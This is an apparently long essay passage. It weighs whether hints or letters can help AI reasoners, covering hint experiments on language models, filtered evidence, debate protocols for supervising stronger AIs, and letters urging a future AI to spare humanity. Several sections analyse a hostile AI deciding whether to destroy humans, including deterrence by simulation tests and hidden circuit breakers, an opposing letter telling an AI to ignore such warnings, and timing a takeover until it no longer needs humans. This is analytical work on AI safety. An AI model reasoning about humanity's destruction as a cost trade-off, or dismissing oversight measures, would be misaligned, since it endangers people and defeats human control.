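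In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Bloom, who had criticised the company's earlier claims, was among the experts who confirmed this one. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI 80 yıllık matematik problemini çözdü*, he wrote that the model had persisted with approaches a person might have abandoned as not worth exploring. He also stressed that mathematicians had considerably improved the proof afterwards. An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted describes the proof as a clever combination of existing ideas from several fields, with no really new technique.

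In terms of Weitzman's boxes, the human experts had probably undervalued this line of thought, and an AI system opened the box anyway. People may therefore need pointers from AI systems at least as often as they can provide them.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all of the 372 results in its October release came from a single agent with a single prompt. If so, the model needed no suggestions about method. Somebody had still given it the problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test doesn't measure the ability to find good questions. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that formulating the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

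Adamczewski and Bloom also gave each model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, a similar library had made no difference to the results. The models may have already known what the papers contained, or they may not have known which page they needed. In the second case, a reference to one paper could have helped more than the whole library.

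### Wrong and misleading hints

The hints discussed so far were all sound, but a hint can also be wrong, or true and irrelevant. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) finds that wrong hints lowered accuracy on medium-difficulty mathematics and some logic puzzles, and affected accuracy on advanced mathematics less. Good and bad hints both changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance more than GPT-4o's.

True hints can also lower a model's accuracy. In an experiment in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), models tackled 40 problems after receiving one or two commonly used theorems that might not apply. Accuracy tended to fall for two of the weaker models, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. In one case, o3-mini had begun correctly with a substitution that used the problem's symmetry. Given an unrelated theorem about averages, it dropped that approach and tried to make the theorem apply.

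A model's own earlier mistakes can also mislead it. *H²R* (2026) describes three-part problems in which the first two answers are meant to help with the third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got the third part right 57.1 per cent of the time when both earlier answers were correct and 23.8 per cent when both were wrong. The paper treats this difference as direct evidence that errors spread. But a model probably gets the first two parts wrong more often on harder problems, so the errors may explain only some of the difference.

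These results break an assumption behind the earlier formula for a pointer's value, s(B − U) − k, which was that an unsound pointer leaves the reasoner's best unaided payoff U unchanged. If an unsound pointer instead lowers that payoff by D, the value becomes

s(B − U) − (1 − s)D − k

Good hints raised the accuracy of the model in *HintMR* by 32 percentage points. If a bad hint lowered it by 10 (an invented figure), hints would be worth accepting only if more than 10/42, or about 24 per cent, of them were good, ignoring the effort of reading them. A stronger reasoner should lose less accuracy from bad hints, because it can notice that a hint isn't leading to a solution and go back. The models that bad hints misled here are all well behind today's best, so bad hints may harm current systems less.

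### Whether better models gain less from hints

A hint for a particular problem loses most of its value once models can solve that problem unaided. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of a set of extremely hard problems in one run, and 17 per cent across two runs combined. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. Hints for those problems would have been valuable to GPT-5 Pro but would be nearly worthless to Astra.

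It is less clear that hints help a better model less on the problems it still fails. Chen and colleagues trained three models with hints from a stronger one. The average improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, across six sets of questions, was smallest for the best of the three, but that model also had far fewer mistakes left to correct.

| Model | Accuracy without hints in training | Accuracy with them | Share of remaining errors removed |
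|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 35.9% | 39.3% | 5.4% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.6% | 45.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 80.7% | 6.6% |

By this measure, the benefit of hints didn't shrink for more capable models. In *HintMR*, their gains were generally larger, probably because a model needs some ability to use a hint. In *Unspoken Hints*, correct hints also helped most on the difficult tasks. These results all come from small or older models, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Still, they suggest that hints help most with problems slightly too hard for a model to solve unaided, and that those problems get harder as the model improves.

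These experiments give little support to the idea that a person's letter could help a superintelligence, because the people and programs that wrote the hints usually had the answer. Qu and colleagues used the openings of complete human solutions as hints. Chen and colleagues' models wrote their own hints, but only after seeing the answer key. Nobody will have an answer key for the problems that a superintelligence finds hard. People might still get ahead of it on a single question, as they did with Go programs on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem.

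A more relevant experiment would have a weak model write hints for a much stronger one, without the answers. In *HintMR*, a small model specially trained to write hints raised another small model's accuracy by 16 points, so the hint-writer doesn't have to be much stronger than the model it helps. The result doesn't show whether a much weaker model could help too.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) discusses a pattern that several groups have found, in which training for better reasoning raises success on the first attempt but lowers it over many attempts. The trained model is more likely to take its usual approach and less likely to find an unusual one, so a hint towards the unusual approach may help it more than before. Using more computation in training may have the opposite effect. On one set of programming problems, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* finds that success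 rose faster with extra attempts for models trained with more computation, which would make it easier to replace hints with extra attempts.

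## An advocate's brief and the problem of selected arguments

The people who wrote hints for language models wanted the models to get the right answer, but someone who asks a future AI to spare humanity wants one particular answer, and would presumably still want it if it were wrong. Alexey Turchin has written a letter making this request, and a commenter objected that his arguments would be "weak evidence at best, given your clear bias".

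Turchin replied that one should analyse arguments before discounting them, and that his strong interest in the outcome might help him find powerful ones. I think he is right about some arguments and the commenter about others. Anyone could check Cole's factors by multiplying them together, so it wouldn't have mattered if somebody had bribed him to announce them. The same is true of any argument the reader can check completely. But suppose a letter warns an AI that it may be in a simulation built to test whether it treats humans kindly. This may sound plausible until somebody suggests the testers could be looking for boldness instead. A reader who checks only the steps in the letter won't find that counterargument, and an advocate has little reason to mention it.

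Turchin thought that offering a deal avoids the problem. If he offers an AI ten paperclips in return for his life, he said, his motive is evidence that he will keep the deal. I don't find this convincing. His wish to live gives him a reason to make the promise, but no obvious reason to keep it once the AI has spared him.

### Three true statements about a box

*Filtered evidence*, a short reference entry, defines the term as evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates it with a clever arguer trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The law forbids him to lie but lets him keep quiet about other signs. If you could examine the box, you could add up the signs yourself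 and ignore his motives. Otherwise you have to consider why he mentioned the stamp.

Suppose the box is equally likely to contain a diamond or be empty, and has ten signs. Each sign points towards a diamond with probability 0.6 if there is one and 0.4 if there isn't, independently of the others. The arguer has seen all ten and truthfully reports three that point towards a diamond. Your conclusion should depend on how he chose those three.

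| How he chose the three signs | Probability of a diamond |
|---|---|
| He picked three signs at random, and all were favourable | 77% |
| He had room for three, and picked favourable ones | 54% |
| He reported every favourable sign he had | 16% |

In the top row, each sign multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, just as an unselected sign would. In the middle row, he could have found three favourable signs on 99 per cent of the boxes with diamonds and on 83 per cent of the empty ones, so his report is very weak evidence. In the bottom row, the other seven signs must all be unfavourable.

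Three true statements in favour of a diamond can therefore make a diamond much less likely. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* makes the same point about arguments, treating each one as a data point. If people show you only their best argument and it is weaker than you expected, you can assume the rest are worse. So Turchin's motivation counts against him if his arguments are poor, because somebody that motivated would have used better ones if he had them.

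The signs could equally be considerations that the reader could think of alone. A logically omniscient reader has already counted all ten, so the arguer can't mislead it by mentioning only three. A very fast reader may be able to work out the other seven before it decides. This links the problem of bias to the redundancy objection. A biased selection can't mislead a reader that already has every relevant argument, but a letter that could benefit a reader could also mislead it.

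### What a sceptical buyer can infer

A reader who can't find the missing considerations may still be able to guess what they are like. The economist Milgrom studied this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer then decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the amount.

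Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and its seller can either prove the number or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to prove theirs. Buyers would then expect an average of 2 from the silent sellers, which gives sellers of 3s a reason to prove theirs, and then sellers of 2s have a reason to do the same. Buyers can conclude that anyone who still says nothing is selling a 1.

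Milgrom proves more generally that, in equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, and the buyer assumes that anything he withheld would have been unfavourable. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives makes estimates that are correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high.

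This result depends on two strong assumptions, that reports can't be false and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom points out that this amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody can verify that about the author of a letter, who may have left out a counterargument to win the reader over or because it never occurred to them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium under second-order uncertainty, which is roughly uncertainty about what the other side knows.

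Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the best few, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. By the same logic, if a letter has room for three reasons and the reader rates them 9, 8 and 2 out of 10, the reader should assume that no unstated reason rates above 2. The weak third reason suggests that the author had run out of strong ones. But human authors may not know which of their reasons a superintelligence would find strong, so they could leave out the best one by mistake.

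### A limit on discounting for selection

To draw such inferences, a reader has to consider why the speaker said one thing and not another. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of idealised reasoners, argues that no computable reasoner can do this perfectly, even with a speaker so simple that the reasoner can predict each of their statements. His argument concerns a listener with four properties:

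- It gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will slowly list every theorem of arithmetic.
- It believes that whatever the speaker says is true.
- It never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute its beliefs.

If the speaker lists enough theorems, the listener becomes more than 50 per cent confident that the list will eventually include every theorem. Since it trusts the speaker, it must then be more than 50 per cent confident of each theorem, including those the speaker hasn't reached. It must also be less than 50 per cent confident of any sentence whose negation is a theorem. A program that could compute the listener's beliefs could therefore separate all the theorems of arithmetic from all the sentences that arithmetic refutes, which no program can do. So no listener has all four properties.

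Demski's argument applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else, but I think it rules out only a perfect correction for bias, not a useful one. It concerns beliefs about infinitely many sentences, and doesn't imply that judging one particular letter takes much work. The speaker in the proof also hides nothing, since it will eventually state every theorem. The difficulty is that taking full account of a speaker can mean taking account of everything they will ever say. A reader can avoid the contradiction by letting some of its beliefs conflict for a while, as Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors do, and can still notice that the third reason in a letter was weak.

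### Two letters to the same reader

Courts hear both sides, so they don't rely on the judge to guess what an advocate has left out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether this competition brings out all the relevant information when each party's claims are verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and already knows enough about the subject and the parties' preferences. For a judge without these advantages, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the judge's need for them.

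A superintelligence would probably count as a sophisticated judge, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong made almost this argument. Another user had posted a letter giving a future AI reasons *not* to preserve humanity, as a counterpoint to the 2023 appeal by Miller and colleagues. When a reader wondered whether the forum should allow such writing, the commenter replied that a superintelligence "could account for this ban" and for what the author would have written without it.

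A less capable reader does gain something from the opposing letter. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI might one day find a use for humans, and that recreating them would take more resources than keeping them in the meantime. According to the letter, they give no calculation, and the AI could get most of the benefit by keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, just as people who want to conserve sloths don't need to support a billion of them. Someone who read only the appeal might compare sparing humanity with destroying it and never consider keeping a small population.

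The reply's author also concedes that some of the appeal's points are valid reasons to keep some humans alive. The concession is better evidence than the same claim in the appeal because he makes it while arguing for the other side.

These two letters are still a poor example of the competition that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. The reply's author is human and says he hopes for mercy, so his interests aren't really opposed to those of Miller and colleagues, and he has no stake in finding the most damaging argument against humanity. Both letters may also omit a consideration that humans tend to overlook. A reader that wanted a true opponent could have a copy of itself attack the appeal, if it could reward the copy for finding real flaws.

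### A weak judge and two strong debaters

AI researchers have studied this kind of contest as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue before a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

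A judge working alone might have to consider all 600 trillion sequences of replies to the earlier ten-turn chess plan. If an opponent chooses the replies most likely to defeat the plan, the judge can follow a single sequence and see who wins. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can solve only problems in P can reach correct verdicts on any problem in PSPACE, provided the debaters are perfect and have unlimited computation. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, however long it runs.

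#### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics questions between people with ordinary limits. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the bad one. The judge could hardly tell such an argument from an honest one, which was also long and could also be ruined by an error in one of its many steps. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

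Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from the RSA challenge. An honest debater can use a test like Lucas's to show that it has factors without finding any. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, she could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They consider their physics debates more worrying because the dishonest arguments had no such feature for a judge to recognize.

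Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely to be sound or to contain one bad step. If the judge checks a thousand steps at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 50.03 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that writing out an argument in steps that a human can judge may be completely infeasible, even when an AI could judge a short version.

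#### Moving the burden of proof

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing what each debater has to do. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

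Suppose Alice is the dishonest debater in the RSA example, and Bob gives each of her two claims a probability of 50 per cent. She gains by challenging one of these figures only if she knows more than Bob about where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average, even if Alice's argument is obfuscated.

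An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. If every correct argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects that claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

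*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from her two-thirds therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of being one she is wrong about. If Bob checks ten such papers, he has about a 94 per cent chance of catching her.

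If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 version Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The new guarantee also covers each question, not just the average over many.

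Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of debate should pay more attention to learning. Experiments have yet to cover many of the hardest cases, including whether to spare humanity, a question with no automatic way to mark the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models with feedback from other AI systems, leaves such "fuzzy" tasks to future work.

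Debate was designed for judges weaker than the debaters, but a superintelligence reading a human's letter would be stronger than the writer. The results about stability still suggest building such a letter on separate reasons, because a case with twelve of them may survive if a few are wrong, while a chain of twenty premises fails if any one is false. Miller and colleagues' long list looks like a set of separate reasons, but its warnings about traps and simulations both depend on the AI's fear of being watched, so one good answer could defeat both.

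### When reading costs more than it returns

The earlier formula for the value of a pointer was s(B − U) − k, where s is the chance that the pointer is sound, B − U is what the reader gains if it is, and k is the cost of reading and checking it. The value is negative when s is less than k/(B − U). In the version of Savage's bet where the bettor would otherwise guess, B − U is £9.

| Chance of being sound | Cost of checking | Value of the message |
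|---|---|---|
| 50% | £1 | £3.50 |
| 5% | £1 | −£0.55 |
| 50% | £6 | −£1.50 |

Advocates who don't care whether their arguments are sound will send more unsound ones, which lowers s. Obfuscating an argument raises k, since the reader may have to check all of it to find one flaw. Reading is worth even less if an unsound argument can lead the reader to a worse decision, as bad hints did with some language models.

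Even when a typical letter isn't worth reading, whether a reader should ignore all letters depends on how much the rare sound one is worth. Suppose a reader receives a thousand letters, exactly one of which is sound, and each takes one unit of effort to read and check. If the sound letter is worth 500 units, reading them all produces a net loss of 500, so ignoring them is better. If it is worth 100,000, ignoring them means missing a net gain of 99,000.

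A quick screening could do better than either extreme. Suppose glancing at a letter takes 0.1 units of effort, and the reader rejects any letter whose opening contains nothing it can check. If this keeps the sound letter and about 50 others, the reader uses 100 units on glancing and 51 on reading. If the sound letter is worth 500 units, the reader comes out 349 ahead. These figures are invented, and advocates who knew about the screening would write openings that pass it, but they would then have to include at least something checkable.

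In the opposing letter, the author tells the AI to disregard all arguments that warn it may be in a simulation, because it can't test them and the people who make them want to control it. He admits that the AI would suffer badly if the warnings were true, but thinks its freedom is worth the risk. An AI that followed this advice would avoid giving in to many empty threats, but it would also ignore a true warning.

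Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. Milgrom considers this equilibrium unnatural because a buyer who received precise and relevant information wouldn't really ignore it. But his model assumes that reading reports takes no time or effort. If it does, a buyer who expects nothing useful has good reason not to read them, and so might never discover that a salesman had started to provide real information.

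## Letters to a future AI and what reading them would save

An AI gains from reading a letter only if the letter contains something the AI lacks when it has to decide. Rolf Nelson wrote one of the earliest such messages in 2007, promising that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. J. Storrs Hall opened a book with a letter asking future AIs to keep the crude consciences people had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with one another.

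*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) combines such ideas with Turchin's own, making about 40 arguments in total. It is written mainly for a "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of an AI that cares only about some pointless goal, and tries to show that such an AI would make more paperclips by keeping humans alive. In a revised version, Turchin (2021) says the letter is meant to help if all other safety measures fail, and gives it about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

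Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and Miller credited Turchin for many of the points in their 2023 appeal. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the appeal as *Epistle to the Successor*, adding a plea for the ecosystems that humans depend on and trying to rely less on human-centred assumptions. He tells the AI that it probably knows the arguments already and can refute them, but he gives them anyway because he can't predict what it will want, or what the world will be like, when it decides. His uncertainty is a good reason to cover many possibilities, but it doesn't show that the AI lacks any of the arguments, because the AI will usually know its own goals and circumstances better than he does.

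### Arguments, promises and requests

The letters contain three kinds of material, and the redundancy objection bears mainly on the arguments.

| Material | Example | Could the reader produce it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Humans may turn out to be useful later, so keep them | Yes, in principle |
| Promises | The authors will treat a respectful AI kindly | No, though it might predict them |
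| Requests to search | Think of better reasons than these | Yes, if it takes up the question |

The reader could derive the letters' argument about simulations. Turchin gives a probability of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is about how it treats its creators. The product is 0.005, so the AI has one chance in 200 of being switched off if it destroys humanity. Turchin thinks treating humans well would take less than a millionth of its resources. Since 0.005 is 5,000 times a millionth, he concludes that the AI should treat them well.

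Turchin's calculation assumes that being switched off in a simulation is as bad for the AI as being switched off in reality. Donald Hobson objected that an AI might value only what happens in the real world. If such an AI is in a simulation, nothing it does there matters to it, so it should act as if it were in the real world. It could accept all three of Turchin's probabilities without changing its plans. To change a reader's plans, an argument has to bear on the reader's goals, as well as being sound and new to them.

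Turchin replied that a developer might test an AI in a simulation and release a copy only if it behaved well. Good behaviour in the test would then lead to more real paperclips, which gives even Hobson's AI a reason to spare the simulated humans. But this reason applies only in simulations that lead to a release. An AI that cares only about the real world should ignore other simulations, so the 0.005 is probably too high for it.

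#### What a promise adds

Turchin argues that the redundancy objection doesn't apply to promises because the AI couldn't have created this information itself. He is right that the AI couldn't derive it from logic alone.

Learning of Nelson's promise helps the hostile AI only to the extent that the promise affects how many simulations somebody will actually run. For the promise to have any effect, humans must build a friendly AI, and that AI must hear of the promise, agree to carry it out, and be able to reproduce the hostile AI closely enough. If each of these four conditions has a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) of being met once the earlier ones are, the promise takes effect one time in 10,000. A friendly AI might also run the simulations without anyone's promise, in which case the promise adds nothing.

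Turchin also offers a deal in which humans build the AI and it is benevolent in return. Vladimir Slepnev, who read Turchin's prize entry in 2017, thought Nelson's idea was the strongest part of the letter but that this extension failed. Both sides have to verify such a deal before they accept it, and humans can't verify that an AI will be benevolent before they build it. If they are going to build it anyway, the AI has no reason to keep its side of the deal.

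The more modest promise of kindness in the 2023 appeal applies only to an AI that has respected humanity. Chakrabarti drops that condition and promises kindness to any AI he believes has interests that count morally. His version is more generous, but it gives the AI less reason to spare humanity, because the AI can expect the same kindness either way.

#### Whether rederiving the letter would preserve its author

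Turchin's oddest reply is that an AI that hadn't read his letter would have to build a model of his mind to reproduce it properly. He would be delighted to be modeled, since he wants to live on in digital form.

But the redundancy objection only requires the AI to reach Turchin's conclusions, which it could do without reproducing his thinking, just as a computer can factor Cole's number without simulating Cole. Predicting the letter's exact wording might take a detailed model of its author, but the AI doesn't need the wording. Even if Turchin were right, the letter would still tell the AI nothing new, and his argument would only support preserving one author, which is much less than he is asking for. The AI also doesn't need to reconstruct the letter, because he has published it.

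### How much time a Young AI would save

Turchin's most important reply is that he is writing for a Young AI rather than a mature superintelligence. A Young AI is his name for a self-improving AI that is above human level but not yet superintelligent. It has rivals, humans may try to switch it off, and it may have to make important choices in the first days or even minutes of its existence. He accepts that a mature superintelligence would reach all his conclusions unaided, but it might do so too late. Turchin therefore grants most of version B but disputes the timing.

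He supports the reply with an estimate. Most of the conclusions in the letter took him a year of thinking. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need

365 days / 100 = 3.65 days.

Turchin says this estimate assumes a simple proportional relationship. It also counts every hour of his year as thinking time. If he put in 2,000 working hours, an AI that never rests would need only 20 hours. A better thinker would also waste less time on bad ideas, although a stronger reasoner can miss what a weaker one sees, as happened with the Go programs.

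The AI also has to check the arguments it reads. Suppose a person would need a month to check all 40. The AI would need about 7 hours, so by Turchin's figure the letter would save it a little under three and a half days. If it had to decide within an hour, it couldn't derive the arguments or check them all, but it might manage to check one. A letter for a hurried reader should therefore put its most easily checked argument first. Turchin, by contrast, deliberately includes weak arguments in the hope that at least one will work, though Slepnev advised him to drop the mentions of ghosts and UFOs.

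The estimate also assumes that the AI makes its decision while it is still young, but another part of the letter casts doubt on this. Turchin argues that a Young AI can't kill everyone without losing the electricity and equipment it runs on, which humans supply. Once it no longer needs humans, perhaps because it has moved into a cloud of tiny robots in the ocean, they can no longer harm it. He concludes that the period in which it could survive without humans but would still be in danger from them is very short and probably doesn't exist.

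If that is right, the AI has a strong reason to wait until it has its own infrastructure. Building this would probably take longer than 3.65 days, so the AI would have time to derive the arguments before it could safely act against humanity. Turchin could answer that an AI may commit itself earlier, for instance by fixing its successor's goals or starting a project it can't easily stop. This is plausible, but then the letter's value depends on such early commitments, not on when the AI becomes able to kill everyone.

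### A year of thought divided among 30,000 agents

Version C of the redundancy objection, that rederivation is too cheap for a letter to matter, looks even stronger if the AI can run many copies of itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a figure that Anthropic published in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If each worked at human speed and they divided Turchin's year perfectly among themselves, they would finish in

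525,600 minutes / 30,000 ≈ 17.5 minutes.

Dividing the work perfectly is unrealistic because some steps have to wait for others. Nobody can answer an objection until someone raises it. For example, Turchin replied to Hobson only after Hobson had commented on an early version. Agents working separately would also repeat one another's ideas, and something would have to compare and combine their results.

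Engineers describe the effect of such steps with Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work has to be done in sequence and n agents divide the rest, the time falls to

f + (1 − f)/n

of what a single agent would need. The table applies this to a year of thought and 30,000 agents at human speed.

| Share of the work done in sequence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | About 9 hours |
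| 1% | About 3.7 days |
| 10% | About 5 weeks |

If 1 per cent of the thinking has to be done in sequence, 30,000 agents are no faster than Turchin's single AI at 100 times human speed. The same effect already appears in software development. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* mentions Amdahl's law and reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A future AI might not have to wait for humans, and its agents could each think much faster than a person. If they ran at 100 times human speed, the 3.7 days would shrink to about 53 minutes.

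Dividing the work also reduces only the time it takes. Thirty thousand agents working for 17.5 minutes still do a year of work between them, and a letter with sound arguments would save nearly all of it. A year of work is only about one part in 30,000 of what the system's agents do annually. Version C therefore survives the test for a reader that has a few days to spare and has already decided to investigate.

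#### Why the search might not begin

All these times start when the system takes up the question. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for over 800 hours in total. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week. But the experimenters had given the agents the problem and a way to measure progress on it, and nobody has a comparable measure for arguments about whether to spare humanity.

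Humans at Anthropic still largely set the research problems. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale the company uses to rate how automated its research is. At the second-highest level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. This level accounted for 26 per cent of the work in August 2026. At the highest level, according to Mint, the AI would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level.

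A superintelligence would presumably choose its own questions. If it were deliberately considering destroying humanity, it would be strange for it not to ask whether this was wise. But it might destroy humanity without ever asking. One comment that Turchin appended to his letter discusses how an AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors. The quickest way would probably be to launch them from Earth, which would boil the oceans. Building them from asteroids instead would delay the AI by perhaps a month, and the commenter guesses that it would lose one part in ten billion of its potential as a result.

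An AI that asked only how to launch the collectors fastest would choose Earth. It could work out in a fraction of a second that this would kill everyone, and perhaps in minutes that keeping them alive was worth a month's delay. But it would do neither calculation unless something made it compare the two plans on more than speed. The useful part of a letter would then be a single question, such as what else the AI would lose by boiling the oceans.

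### When judging the arguments costs more than sparing humanity

Turchin also offers an AI a reason to spare humanity without first investigating whether it is in a simulation. Answering that question might require modeling other AIs and much of the universe, so sparing humanity could use fewer resources than finding out whether it has to.

He estimates that sparing humanity would take little material. He allows 10 tons per person for life in a space station, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²¹ tons, and he assumes that the inner solar system contains about as much accessible solid material again. Housing humanity would therefore use less than one part in 100 billion of the material available. The estimate doesn't cover leaving the Earth alone, which he admits would take up far more resources than any other way of preserving people.

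Suppose that destroying humanity would gain the AI 1 unit and that judging the arguments would use up 2. (All figures in this example are invented.) At best, the AI would learn that destruction is safe, which is worth 1. So investigating is always worse than sparing everyone without investigating, as Turchin says.

But the AI could also destroy humanity without investigating. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units by doing so if Turchin's warnings are true. If it gives them a probability of 1 per cent, it expects to lose 10 units by ignoring them, so it spares humanity. If it gives them one chance in 2,000, it expects to lose only 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit it gains by destroying humanity, so it goes ahead. It still has no reason to investigate, because investigating would use 2 units and save at most 0.5 on average. When judging the warnings takes too much effort, the AI acts on what it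 already believed, so Turchin needs a reader that already takes them fairly seriously.

Turchin's best answer is that the AI can postpone the question. If it spares humanity now, it can investigate later, when it controls a galaxy and the work is trivial, whereas destroying humanity can't be undone. This is a good reply if the AI loses little by waiting. A mature superintelligence could wait with almost no loss, but it could also judge the arguments with almost no effort. A Young AI might need significant resources to judge them, but waiting is risky for it as well. Turchin thinks it would regard being switched off as a billion times worse than losing the atoms in human bodies. The estimate that the AI would give up one part in 100 billion leaves out that risk.

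In other parts of the letter, Turchin tries to make thinking difficult or risky for an AI. He lists "philosophical landmines", problems such as why anything exists at all, and hopes that a hostile AI will halt while trying to solve them. An AI that stops when further thought isn't worth the effort would be in little danger of this. He also warns that humans may have hidden circuit breakers that shut an AI down when it first thinks about disobeying, so that even checking for them is unsafe. An AI that believed this would have a reason not to look for them, but it could hardly weigh the rest of the letter either, since asking whether to spare humanity involves thinking about what would happen if it didn't.

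A commenter suggested that the AI could protect itself by having an isolated copy of itself read anything new, then deleting the copy and avoiding the text if it turned out to be harmful. This would limit the harm from a dangerous letter, but the AI would still use resources to read a useless one.

### What the option-value argument is worth to different readers

All three letters argue that the AI should keep humans because it may later find a use for them. Killing everyone is irreversible, and an AI that is still learning should expect its views about what is useful to change. Suppose keeping humans would take one part in 100 billion of its resources. If the AI sees one chance in a million that they will turn out to be worth one part in 10,000 of those resources, their expected value is one part in ten billion, ten times what keeping them would require.

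An AI could easily derive the point about irreversible choices. Turchin produced about 40 arguments in a year, so an AI working at 100 times human speed would need about two hours for an average one, and this one is simpler than average. The idea is also common in human writing, so an AI trained on that writing would probably have seen it many times.

The earlier formula for the value of a pointer was s(B − U) − k. To apply it to a letter, suppose that the AI's payoff is 100 if it spares humanity and the argument is sound, and 90 if it destroys humanity. Then B is 100, and U is the payoff the AI would get without the letter if the argument is sound. Let s, the chance that the argument is sound for this reader, be 0.5, and let k be the payoff the AI loses by reading and checking the argument. All the numbers are illustrative.

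| Reader | U | k | Value of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young AI with no time to derive it | 90 | 1 | 4 |
| Young AI that would derive it at a cost of 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Mature superintelligence that would derive it at a cost of 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Mature superintelligence that would never raise the question | 90 | 0.001 | 4.999 |
| Logically omniscient reasoner | 100 | 0 | 0 |

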